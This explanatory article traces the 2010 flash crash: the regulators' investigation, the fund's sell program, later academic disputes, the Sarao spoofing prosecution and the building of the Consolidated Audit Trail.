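The length of the crash depends on how one explains it. If the program that started selling at 14:32 set it off, it lasted about 28 minutes. But the steep fall began only at about 14:41, and the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, spoke of a 20-minute period in which the markets had failed to perform their function of setting prices. The preliminary report of 18 May came after 12 days, about 860 times as long as that 20-minute period, and the joint report came after 147 days, about 10,600 times as long. The joint report's publication date is uncertain by a day. The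 CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists it under 30 September, while an SEC press release (2010) gives 1 October.

### Asking for the records and putting them in order

The agencies were under pressure to explain the crash immediately. On 11 May, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called "We don't know" an unacceptable answer in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* (2010). The same day, the SEC (2010) announced a joint advisory committee of outside experts, whose first subject would be the crash.

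When the committee met on 24 May, staff from both agencies described what information they had and what they lacked (transcript in SEC, 2010). The CFTC had the easier task because all E-Mini trading takes place on one exchange, where a single system matches every order. Andrei Kirilenko, a CFTC economist, told the committee that his team could therefore rebuild the E-Mini's order book, including who had cancelled which orders and when.

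The same shares traded on several exchanges, on private trading systems, and inside brokerage firms that filled their customers' orders themselves. Completed trades were easy to get because they appear on a public record, the consolidated tape. But a list of trades doesn't show whether buyers had withdrawn before the price fell. To find that out, SEC staff needed the orders that people had placed and then cancelled. By 24 May the exchanges had sent the SEC only the top of each order book, the best prices on offer at each moment. The staff had not yet analysed the deeper orders.

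To rebuild a full order book, an investigator starts from a known state and applies every new order, change, cancellation and trade in sequence. The CFTC and SEC staffs' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes hundreds of millions of data points for a few hours of trading. Six days later, Gregg Berman of the SEC told the committee that rebuilding some of the order books meant handling tens of billions of data points. The firms and exchanges supplying the data had no standard format and no fully automated way to collect it, so staff also had to check each set before using it.

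Timing was a harder problem than the volume of data. The records carried time stamps to the millisecond, but the clocks did not match, and messages took different lengths of time to travel between systems. Berman explained that an order stamped one millisecond before another had not necessarily come first. In the raw data, some trades seemed to have been made while a better price was available on another exchange, but that price may have appeared only afterwards.

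The SEC staff grouped all the data by the second. This reduced the false sequences, though a trade near the boundary between two seconds could still be placed in the wrong one. Grouping also lost the order of events within each second. At the worst moment, fast traders were exchanging about 1,900 E-Minis a second, and one of the main questions was whether futures had pulled shares down or the reverse. The grouped data could show this for the minutes of the decline, when the lags between markets were long enough to see, but not for the quickest reactions.

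Committee members asked questions that the staff could not yet answer. Robert Engle, an economist who had won the Nobel Prize for his work on volatility, asked whether the loss of liquidity was extraordinary or normal when prices swing. Kirilenko replied that his team would have to compare 6 May with other days. Berman could not answer Maureen O'Hara, a finance professor at Cornell, who asked whether the private data feeds that exchanges sold to fast traders had been out of sync with the public feed, leaving some people trading on older prices than others.

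Records could show that a firm had stopped trading but not why, so staff interviewed many large market participants, including firms that traded between futures and shares and firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell. These firms said their automated systems had shut off when prices moved beyond preset limits. Managers then had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the prices were data errors, whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with half of a hedged position, and whether their computers could handle almost ten times the normal volume. Several feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about yet.

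The firms gave these explanations in interviews with regulators who could have punished them. The trades at a penny independently confirm that the usual buyers had left, but the evidence for why they left comes from the interviews.

### What the regulators knew after 12 days

The preliminary report already gave the times of the event, the size of the fall, the five-second pause and the rebound. It also showed that about 86% of securities had stayed within 10% of their 14:40 price even at their lowest point. ETFs made up about 70% of the securities that had dropped by 60% or more. The staff had found no evidence of a typing error, computer hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out.

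On causes, they offered six working hypotheses:

- Selling in index products such as the E-Mini and selling in individual shares might have fed each other, with one market leading.
- Buyers might have disappeared, possibly because electronic market makers withdrew.
- Different rules on different exchanges might have slowed trading in one place while it carried on as normal elsewhere.
- Stub quotes might have allowed the absurd prices.
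- Stop-loss orders and orders to sell at any price might have added to the fall.
- Some feature of ETFs might have made them especially vulnerable.

The list left almost every question open, including which market had moved first. The FIA, a futures trade association, reported in its account of the 24 May meeting, *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting of joint Advisory Committee* (2010), that the staff had not identified the exact causes.

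Yet the investigators had already found the seller. About 250 firms had processed E-Mini trades for thousands of accounts between 14:00 and 15:00, and CFTC staff had concentrated on the ten largest buyers and the ten largest sellers. Nearly all of these had both bought and sold. One account had only sold, from about 14:32 to about 14:51, and its sales were about 9% of the volume traded in that time. A footnote in the preliminary report cites evidence that the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, gave to Congress on 11 May, so the agency seems to have identified the account within five days of the crash. The report did not name the account's owner because US law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose such details.

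The staff therefore spent most of the remaining 135 days working out what the sale had done. In May, for example, they had measured one account's share of the trading at 9%, which was large. By September they knew that 9% was a setting in a program, which made the program sell faster whenever anybody else traded more.

### The causal account of September

The account in the joint report runs as follows:

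1. *An investor chose an unusual way to sell.* At 14:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. In the 12 months before 6 May only two other single-day sales had been as large. The same group had made one of them, and then it had combined manual trading with programs that did take account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

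2. *Fast traders bought first.* High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in large quantities but rarely hold much for long, probably took the first batches. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Other investors also bought, and so did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets.

3. *The fast traders sold again.* From 14:41 to 14:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to bring their holdings down. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, over a third of the market's volume.

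4. *The program sold faster.* It responded to the higher volume even though lasting buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

5. *Contracts went round in a circle.* For about 15 seconds from 14:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and resold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly to one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect. Standing orders to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

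6. *Arbitrageurs carried the fall into shares.* They bought E-Minis, which had become cheap, and sold SPY or the individual shares in the index. So the price of shares fell by a similar amount.

7. *Share traders withdrew.* The falling prices tripped the automatic limits that firms described in the interviews. Brokers that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent most or all of them to the exchanges instead, where few buyers remained. Some orders reached the stub quotes.

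The fourth step depends on the difference between volume and demand. Suppose that an investor sells 1,000 contracts to one fast trader, who sells them to a second, who sells them to a third. Volume is now 3,000 contracts, but none of these traders wants to keep them. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 270 contracts in the next minute, rather than the 90 it would sell if only the investor's sale counted. If the fast traders pass those around as well, volume rises again and the program sells even faster.

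This account answered several questions left open in May. It placed the disruption in the E-Mini before the one in shares, and it included the kind of baseline Engle had asked for. Investors selling for longer-term reasons sold about 15 times as much, net, as in the same 13 minutes of the previous three days, while those buying for longer-term reasons bought about 10 times as much. On O'Hara's question, the staff concluded that delays in market data had not been the primary factor, in a passage quoted in The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. They did find that uncertainty about the data had influenced traders. The committee was still discussing delays in public and private feeds on 5 November, according to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Minutes of November 5, 2010 Meeting* (2010).

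### How much the big sale explains

The program accounted for less than half of the selling by longer-term sellers, according to the report's figures. Between 14:32 and 14:45, it sold about 35,000 contracts, while all longer-term sellers, including the program, sold more than 80,000, net. Longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

The program also sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes after the pause, while prices were rising rapidly. It was selling nearly 7,000 contracts a minute, against about 2,700 a minute before the pause. If the sale alone had been enough to drive the price down, the faster selling should have stopped the recovery, but buyers had come back. This fits the staff's view that the sale hit a market already short of buyers, but it makes the sale a much weaker explanation by itself.

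One set of numbers is hard to reconcile with the program speeding up. If 140,000 contracts were about a third of the volume from 14:41 to 14:44, the total was roughly 420,000. The program's target of 9% would be about 38,000 contracts, more than it sold in the whole 13 minutes from 14:32 to 14:45. The figures fit if the staff counted each contract twice, once for its buyer and once for its seller, but the executive summary has no note on this. Otherwise, the program was selling well below its target when, in the official account, it was selling fastest.

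The staff also never explained why the fund group had chosen a program that ignored price. In the New York Times summary quoted in the same blog post, officials' only speculation was that it was already late in the trading day. Officials identified the seller to the newspaper as Waddell & Reed Financial, of Overland Park, Kansas. The company repeated its statement from May that it had sold because it feared the European crisis would spread to the United States. Barclays Capital had supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed had chosen the settings.

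Readers drew different conclusions from the joint report. On the day of its release, *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) said that "there was no one culprit" and began with the nervous market. The Trade called the fund's program the "smoking gun" in its headline. The New York Times wrongly described contracts that changed hands 27,000 times with only 200 actually bought or sold. Traders had bought and sold all 27,000, and their holdings had grown by 200. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* went beyond the report's summary and declared that there had been no market manipulation, which a later spoofing prosecution would challenge.

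Better records would probably have shortened the work. Adam Sussman of the research firm TABB Group told The Trade that with a single audit trail of all orders, which the SEC was then proposing, the report might have taken a few weeks instead of five months. He doubted that the time saved was worth $4 billion, and he saw nothing in the report to suggest that the audit trail would have reduced the damage on the day.

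### Trading pauses before the explanation

The regulators acted before they had explained the crash. In their preliminary report of 18 May, they said they expected the exchanges and FINRA to propose circuit breakers that would automatically pause trading in individual shares. By the committee's meeting six days later, they had published a proposal for ten days of public comment. Schapiro told the committee that "regardless of the triggering cause" various factors had magnified the first price swings.

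The pauses began in June, about five weeks after the crash and 16 weeks before the joint report, as a six-month trial due to end on 10 December. If an S&P 500 share's price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. CFTC and SEC staff hoped that a pause would give both people and programs time to bring in more buyers.

To design this rule, the regulators needed to know that some prices had moved much too far, which the rebound had shown within half an hour. They also needed a threshold that would catch wild movements without stopping ordinary trading. The preliminary figures suggested that a 10% limit would have affected roughly one security in seven on 6 May, although they measured falls from the 14:40 price rather than moves within five minutes. There was also some evidence that a pause could help, because the E-Mini's price had turned upwards immediately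 after its own five-second pause. But that was a single case with nothing to compare it to, and sellers might have been running out anyway.

Regulators could introduce the new trading pauses without knowing who had sold, whether futures had led shares, or in which millisecond each event had happened. They also didn't have to settle a dispute about an earlier kind of pause. The New York Stock Exchange already slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply. Some people argued that this had made the crash worse by sending orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought it had drawn in buyers and softened the fall. In May, the staff had not decided which view was right. The answer mattered less for the new pauses because they applied at every US trading venue at once, so orders had nowhere else to go.

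But the early trial started too narrowly, with only the S&P 500 shares, even though the staff had already found that ETFs made up most of the worst-hit securities. By the time of the joint report, the regulators had added selected ETFs and the rest of the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies. They didn't need a finished causal account for that correction either, only a list of the securities that had crashed.

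The pauses also dealt only with the later part of the crash. They would have stopped trading in a share that was falling toward a penny, but they did not limit a program that sold futures without regard to price. In June the regulators could not have known how much that mattered, because they had not yet worked out how the program behaved.

Other measures moved more slowly, including rules on stub quotes, which needed hardly any explanation. The staff had suspected stub quotes from the start, and an analyst at TowerGroup, quoted by WatersTechnology, thought eliminating them was one of the few concrete steps that would be relatively easy. On 5 November, six months after the crash, Schapiro still described the rules as planned. At the same meeting, Gensler asked the committee what extra protection, if any, the markets needed against the risks of algorithmic trading, the question that the September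 account had made most pressing. The CFTC dates the committee's recommendations to 18 February 2011, 288 days after the crash.

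## 2011 to 2020: new explanations and a spoofing prosecution

By October 2010 many commentators thought they knew what had caused the flash crash. The Economist attributed it to "One big, bad trade" in *What caused the flash crash?* (2010). Chilton blamed no single culprit but still wrote "Now that we know what happened" before he turned to new rules. Paul Zubulake, the analyst who had ruled out market manipulation when quoted in WatersTechnology, thought the main lesson was that high-frequency traders had not been responsible.

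Economists then spent years re-examining the same half hour, and in April 2015 the US government charged a man with manipulating the E-Mini market on the day of the crash. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) admitted that "we still don't know exactly what went down".

### A disputed early warning

Seven weeks after the joint report, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, argued that the trouble had begun well before the big sale at 14:32. O'Hara was the finance professor who had questioned the regulators' staff in May. They started from the fact that market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed people. Economists call the flow of orders from such people toxic. A market maker who suspects toxic orders will offer worse prices or stop trading.

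Their measure of toxicity, VPIN, works by dividing trading into buckets of equal volume and estimating how many trades in each were started by buyers and how many by sellers:

VPIN = average over recent buckets of |sales − purchases| ÷ bucket size

A bucket of 1,000 contracts with 700 sales and 300 purchases scores 0.4, and a balanced one scores zero. By this measure, orders in the E-Mini grew more toxic in the hours and days before the crash. This finding supports the regulators' view that the sale hit a market already short of buyers, offers a reason for the shortage, and suggests that someone could have watched for the danger on the day. The economists proposed a financial contract based on VPIN that market makers could use to manage the risk.

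Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and that it predicted short-run price swings poorly. In their rejoinder, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) called this incorrect and said the criticism was aimed at a method they didn't recommend.

Much of the quarrel concerned how to tell purchases from sales. Easley and his colleagues estimated the split from price changes over short stretches of trading. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, Andersen and Bondarenko used quotes as well as trades to work out which side had started each trade. Against this benchmark, the Easley team's estimates were less accurate than those from a simple rule that checks whether each price is higher or lower than the last. Andersen and Bondarenko concluded that VPIN appeared to predict price swings only because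 growing swings caused errors in the estimates. If so, VPIN was responding to turbulence that had already started. Their benchmark makes this the stronger evidence, although it comes from one side of the dispute. VPIN could also have been unusually high before the crash even if it peaked afterward.

### What 15,000 accounts did

Andrei Kirilenko, the CFTC economist who had described the agency's E-Mini data to the advisory committee, studied how different kinds of trader had behaved. *The Flash Crash*, which he wrote with Kyle and others, used the exchange's confidential record of every completed E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, including the account on each side.

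They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Accounts that bought and sold steadily on the three days before the crash but kept their holdings close to zero counted as intermediaries. The 16 busiest of these were classed as high-frequency traders, and the other 190 or so as market makers. Accounts whose net purchases or sales for the day were at least 15% of their trading volume counted as longer-term buyers or sellers.

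The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, while the mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. These figures support the joint report's claim that the intermediaries could not have absorbed the sale.

The researchers also found that the high-frequency traders had traded in their usual pattern. From second to second, they tended to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling, as they had on the previous three days. Market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

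Kirilenko and colleagues described the role of high-frequency traders differently in successive versions of their paper. In May 2011 they wrote that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In May 2014 they wrote that the traders had not caused it but had contributed by rushing to trade ahead of others. In the summary of the published article, they wrote only that the traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. All three statements can be true, because traders who normally sell into a falling price will make a crash worse by behaving normally.

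The joint report's account of the E-Mini drew partly on the first version of this study, so the study is not an independent check on the regulators. It also covers only completed trades, so its data omit orders that were cancelled before anyone accepted them.

### Broken links and late prices

In the official account, arbitrageurs spread the fall from the E-Mini to SPY and other shares. Menkveld and Yueshen examined this connection in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*. They had trading records from Waddell & Reed, the company that made the large sale, and snapshots of the E-Mini order book taken every 25 milliseconds.

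They estimated that the prices of the E-Mini and SPY diverged at about 14:44:27, a minute before the exchange paused trading, and realigned at about 14:53:33. When arbitrage stops, someone selling E-Minis is no longer in effect also selling to everyone who wants to buy shares. The seller has to rely on buyers in the E-Mini market alone, so each sale pushes the price down further. They added in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash.

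Menkveld and Yueshen described their evidence as suggestive. They did not dispute that the sale mattered, but they found that arbitrage was no longer keeping the two prices together during the last minute before the pause, when the E-Mini fell fastest. This conflicts with the idea that arbitrage spread the fall throughout.

Menkveld and Yueshen also contradicted Nanex, a market data company that had argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately. They found, according to the summary by Kirilenko and colleagues, that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

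Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, used fuller data than any earlier study. They had every change to the ten best prices on each side of the E-Mini order book, to the millisecond, and every displayed order for SPY on Nasdaq. Normally, orders for SPY in New Jersey shifted 7 to 8 milliseconds after a price change in Chicago. Traders in New Jersey kept reacting this way right up to the pause, even after the two prices had separated, and then orders stopped responding until about 14:55. The researchers suspected that arbitrageurs had reached the limits on how much they could hold, after minutes of buying E-Minis and selling shares without a chance to reverse the trades.

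Aldrich and his colleagues also found that some trades in SPY reached the public feed late. From 14:42:45, trades made away from the exchanges arrived with old, higher prices but looked current, so the price on the feed flickered between old and current values. The rules required a "late" label only after 90 seconds. The delay grew to that length at 14:46:18, when the label appeared and the flickering stopped. The researchers counted 878 quarter-seconds on 6 May in which prices differed by more than 50 cents, and no more than one on any of the other 33 days they checked.

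Market makers may have withdrawn because their programs couldn't tell which price was right. If so, this would be a significant correction, because investigators had concluded in the joint report that delays in market data were not the primary factor. But the rush of trading may also have caused the delays, and the researchers called their results preliminary. They also questioned how much the five-second pause had helped, because by their reading the market kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed.

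But they sided with the regulators on the main cause. They simulated a market with two fast traders who followed any clear movement in the price, and a third participant who stood for everyone else and traded at random. When the third participant had 70% of the turns, 11 of 100 simulated sessions ended in a crash. When the researchers tilted this participant's orders towards selling by about 9%, to represent the fund's program, the number rose to 22. The simulation shows that the official account is possible, but not that this happened on the day, because the researchers had built the fast traders to sell into a fall.

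### The arrest of Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a 36-year-old who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. US authorities then made public two cases against him. The Justice Department accused him of fraud, manipulation and spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. In a civil case, the CFTC (2015) alleged that he had contributed to the market conditions that led to the flash crash.

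The charges became public 1,811 days after the crash, about 130,000 times the crash's 20-minute duration. *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015), a blog post for CAIA, an association of investment analysts, describes its writer's earlier belief that the crash was already a matter for historians.

### How the layered orders worked

The E-Mini's price moves in steps of 0.25 points, and the exchange showed every trader the orders waiting at the ten nearest prices on each side. Traders and their programs could take a long queue of sellers as a sign that the price was about to fall. Sarao exploited this with modified off-the-shelf trading software, according to the CFTC:

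1. The program placed four to six large sell orders at once, at neighbouring prices. The lowest was at least three or four steps above the best price on offer, so buyers would reach other sellers first.
2. When the market price moved, the program moved all the orders by the same amount. Other traders could still see them but were unlikely to accept them.
3. If the apparent supply frightened others into selling, the price dropped and Sarao could buy cheaply.
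4. He cancelled the orders without having sold anything through them. If the price then recovered, he could sell what he had bought at a profit.

BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015) reproduces the prosecutors' account of 6 May 2010. That morning, when the best offer was 1,163.25, Sarao placed orders to sell 500 or 600 E-Mini contracts at each of four prices from 1,164.00 to 1,164.75. He cancelled them all less than seven minutes later. By then the E-Mini had fallen 0.39%, and he had bought 1,606 contracts and sold 1,032 through other orders.

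The main episode ran from 12:17 to 14:40 New York time. Sarao began with five orders of 600 contracts each and added a sixth at about 14:13, for a total of 3,600. The program changed or replaced the orders more than 19,000 times, and none was filled. Prosecutors said the orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the order book, and that by the end they nearly equalled the whole buy side. Sarao also placed 135 other sell orders, of 188 or 289 contracts each, between 13:33 and 14:45, and cancelled 132. He made about $879,000 that day.

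The figure of 20 to 29% probably covers only the ten price levels that traders could see. Sarao's 3,600 contracts were worth about $200 million, while standing orders to buy E-Minis totaled $2.65 billion at 14:30, according to the joint report. His block could hardly have equaled the whole buy side ten minutes later unless the prosecutors were counting a much smaller set of orders. Counting only the visible levels is reasonable in a spoofing case, because orders that traders can't see can't mislead them. But Sarao's share of all standing orders to sell was almost certainly much lower.

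### Why the joint report missed him

The CFTC's search for the largest buyers and sellers was unlikely to pick out Sarao. His layering program produced trades in only 81 contracts all day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). A search limited to completed trades would have shown only those and the few thousand contracts he bought and sold in other ways, in a market where millions changed hands.

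But the CFTC could also trace cancelled orders to the accounts that had placed them, and Sarao stood out in those records. If each change to an order is counted by the number of contracts in it, his changes that day totaled more than 20 million contracts, while the rest of the market's totaled fewer than 19 million.

The staff had also noticed the effect of orders like his. Their preliminary report mentioned a large imbalance between sell and buy orders and connected it with the sudden loss of buyers. They seem to have taken the imbalance as a sign of nervousness across the market, without asking who had placed the orders. The timing may also have misled them, since Sarao's program stopped at 14:40:12 and the investigation concentrated on the minutes after the fund began selling, above all from 14:41. The CFTC did not explain the omission when it announced the case, so these reasons are inferences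 from what its staff did and published.

According to WNYC's *Trader Charged in Connection with Market 'Flash Crash'*, Sarao boasted in an email to a broker weeks after the crash that he had just been rude to an exchange official who had questioned some of his trades. The email came months before the joint report, but it's unclear whether the exchange told the CFTC's investigators about the official's doubts.

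The case apparently began with an outsider. On the day of the arrest, the law firm Hagens Berman announced that a whistleblower it represented had prompted both cases. On its case page, the firm says the investigation followed his complaint under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. The firm has an interest in crediting its client. The CFTC thanked the exchange, the FBI and several British agencies without mentioning an informant, but the law limits what it can disclose about whistleblowers.

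If the firm is right, the regulators needed an outsider to tell them what to look for, even though they had the complete records. Outsiders could see large orders appear and disappear in the exchange's public data, but only the exchange and the regulators could see who had placed them.

The CFTC alleged that Sarao used the layering program on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015. *The UK Flash Crash Spoofer Case Brings More Questions Than Answers* (2015), a blog post by the brokerage firm Themis Trading, blamed a lack of oversight for letting the manipulation continue for five years.

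### How far he caused the crash

The government's argument starts with the size and timing of the orders. For more than two hours before the crash, Sarao made sellers look far more numerous than they were, and many trading programs respond to the order book. In a declaration for the CFTC, Terence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley, said that the layering program had been active during the flash crash and had contributed to the imbalance (discussed in Lofchie, *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*). The E-Mini also fell 3.61% while the main block of orders was in place.

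Sarao's profits are further evidence that other traders reacted to his false orders, because the orders could hardly have earned him anything otherwise. He later admitted to at least $12.8 million in illicit gains between 2009 and 2014.

But the timing also weakens the government's case. Sarao withdrew the main block at 14:40:12, about a minute before the steep fall began. If those orders were holding the price down, removing them should have helped it recover. Hendershott's statement that the program was active "during" the crash is accurate only if the crash began with the fund's sale at 14:32. Sarao kept placing other false orders until 14:45, but each was much smaller and he cancelled most of them. The earlier fall of 3.61% also came on a day of bad news from Europe, when share prices were dropping anyway.

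Sarao used the same technique on hundreds of other days without a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with the surrounding weeks and found that the order book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May.

They then measured how much such orders usually move the price. On 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they compared the surplus of sell orders in each five-second interval with the price change in the next. They estimated that a block of 2,400 contracts at the fourth to seventh price levels, which the complaint described as Sarao's most common strategy, would lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one percent). The E-Mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause.

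That comparison is a little unfair to the government, because Sarao kept his main block in place for 2 hours and 23 minutes. If the same small effect had recurred every five seconds, it would have totaled about 23 basis points, roughly 6% of the fall during that period. But when the researchers left out 6 May, the day of the crash, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They pointed out that including that day could produce a false link if Sarao had been spoofing heavily while the price fell for other reasons.

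Their method averages over ordinary days, so its results may not apply to a market that is running out of buyers. The average also combines many moments when nobody reacted with a few when somebody did, and a spoofer profits from those few. The researchers accepted that they could not rule out that some trading programs had been set to stop buying if the order book became lopsided enough, because nobody outside the trading firms knew how those programs had worked.

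Sarao's orders probably made a weak market look weaker, and they may have discouraged some buyers before the fund's sale began. The evidence does not show that the crash depended on him. Aldrich and colleagues thought it would probably have happened anyway, because the unsettled market and the way the fund sold were enough to explain it. They argued that even if his orders had been the final trigger, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

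### What he admitted and what the court found

Sarao pleaded guilty on 9 November 2016, two days after his extradition to the United States, to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. According to a Reuters story carried by Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), he was the second person convicted of criminally spoofing US futures markets. The story also said he was charged with having "contributed to" the flash crash. But the Justice Department's page on the case, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, doesn't mention the crash in its summary of what he admitted. He admitted placing thousands of false orders between January 2009 and April 2014, and that these had led others to trade when they otherwise wouldn't have.

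Sarao's spoofing conviction cannot have been for his orders on 6 May 2010, because the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011. In November 2016, however, the court in a civil case found that he had manipulated the E-Mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and ordered him to pay more than $38 million. Manipulating a price means making it artificial, which may involve moving it by only a fraction of a percent. A spoofing conviction requires even less, since prosecutors have to prove that the trader intended to cancel the orders, but not that the orders had any particular effect on the market.

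According to the order, Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which contributed to a sudden loss of buyers, which, together with other events, contributed to the collapse. For the later steps, the order refers to the regulators' preliminary report of 18 May 2010, which offered only working hypotheses about the cause. Sarao had agreed to the order, so no trial tested Hendershott's analysis against the one by Aldrich and colleagues, which had appeared ten months earlier.

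The investigators could attribute the false orders to Sarao with near certainty because the exchange's records tied each order to an account and he admitted what he had done. Attributing the crash to him would require knowing how other traders and their programs would have behaved without his orders, which no record of the day can show directly.

He was sentenced on 28 January 2020, almost ten years after the crash. The original 22 counts carried a combined maximum of 380 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Judge Virginia Kendall gave him a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked her not to send him back to prison, because he had helped them build cases against other traders. She nevertheless referred to the seriousness of what had happened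 on 6 May 2010. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* noted that his share in it was still much debated.

### Rules built on an incomplete account

By then, regulators had spent years making rules based on the 2010 account. The gap in that account made little difference to the trading pauses, or to most of the measures Chilton called for in October 2010, such as limits on how far a price may move and procedures for bringing buyers back. These work the same way no matter who starts a price fall.

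The omission mattered much more for enforcement. Congress had already banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act, so the ban did not depend on a correct explanation of the crash. But regulators still had to look for spoofers, and the official account gave them no particular reason to search the cancelled orders of 6 May for one. The CFTC alleged that Sarao was still manipulating the E-Mini in April 2015, four and a half years after the joint report. The agency then added him to the list of causes through court filings and press releases, so the correction to the joint report has no single date.

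FINRA addressed one possible cause of the crash, delayed trade reports, before anyone had published evidence of them. On 6 May 2010 firms had 90 seconds to report trades made away from the exchanges, so late SPY prices could pass as current for that long. FINRA cut the limit to 30 seconds on 1 November 2010 and to 10 seconds in November 2013. Aldrich and his colleagues described the late prices more than two years after the second cut, and they still could not say whether the delays had helped cause the crash.

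## 2012 to 2026: the audit trail built to speed up the next investigation

CFTC staff had analysed the whole E-Mini order book by early July 2010, two months after the flash crash, because a single exchange held it. SEC staff needed nearly five months to do the same for shares, according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). They first tried to combine the records that exchanges and FINRA already kept, but couldn't remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They eventually merged order books from four exchanges, more than 5.3 billion records, which still covered only an estimated 90% of the day's orders and trades.

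The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders for US shares and for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. The agency proposed it on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, and adopted the rule on 11 July 2012. The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that they had fully implemented the system on 15 July 2024. The system was meant to save a few months in each investigation. It took more than 14 years to build, about 35 times as long as the investigation that prompted it.

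### What each record holds

Before the CAT, to find out which customers had traded, regulators had to send requests to brokers through a system called electronic blue sheets. Brokers sent back records of completed trades, generally with the date but not the time. A full reply could take days or weeks, and the same customer might appear under different names at different brokers. Exchanges and FINRA also kept records of orders, but these usually identified only the broker.

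Under the 2012 rule, brokers and exchanges report each step in the life of an order, from the moment someone places it until it trades or the customer cancels it. A record contains:

- a code for the customer
- a code for the firm or exchange making the report, and for the one to which it sends the order
- the date and time
- the terms of the order, such as price and size, and any changes to them
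- for a completed trade, the price, the quantity and whether the firm was trading for itself or for a customer

Suppose a customer asks broker A to sell 10,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends 6,000 shares to one exchange and 4,000 to another. The SEC originally wanted every firm handling the order to give it the same identifier. The final rule let each firm use its own identifier, provided that the database's operator could join the records afterwards.

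The audit trail's operator, a subsidiary of FINRA, links reports about the same order using what the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) calls a "daisy chain approach". In a simplified example, firm A reports that it sent order A1 to firm B. Firm B reports that it received A1 and sent it on as B1 and B2, and the exchanges report receiving B1 and B2. The operator matches identifiers that appear in two reports and gives the whole chain one number.

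Because both sides report each handover, a missing or mistaken report leaves a visible break. FINRA's older system had such breaks too, but nobody repaired them. In the winter of 2011–12, about 0.5% of each day's events stayed unmatched, and over a 26-month period the share was more than twice as high.

### Clocks and deadlines

Under the plan that the SEC approved in 2016 for running the database, a broker's clock may differ from official US time by up to 50 milliseconds, and an exchange's by up to 100 microseconds. Two brokers' clocks can therefore disagree by up to 100 milliseconds, while Aldrich and his colleagues found that traders in New Jersey usually reacted to prices in Chicago within 8 milliseconds. Investigators could often tell from the exchanges' records which of two orders arrived first, but not from the brokers' records which firm decided first.

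The chain of identifiers solves part of this problem. An order can't reach an exchange before the broker has sent it, whatever the clocks show. This puts the steps of a single order in sequence, but it doesn't help with two unrelated orders.

The SEC relaxed the timetable for the data in March 2026. The deadlines below are in New York time, and T is the day of the trade.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
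| T+1, 08:00 | Brokers and exchanges report the day's events |
| T+1, 12:00 | The operator finishes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
| T+2, 08:00 | Regulators can use the raw data |
| T+3, 08:00 | Firms send their corrections |
| T+6, 08:00 | Regulators can use corrected and linked data |

Regulators used to get the linked data a little sooner. Until September 2025 the operator had to supply provisional links by 21:00 on T+1 and final ones by T+5, according to the law firm Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025). The operator now makes provisional links only if a regulator asks for them.

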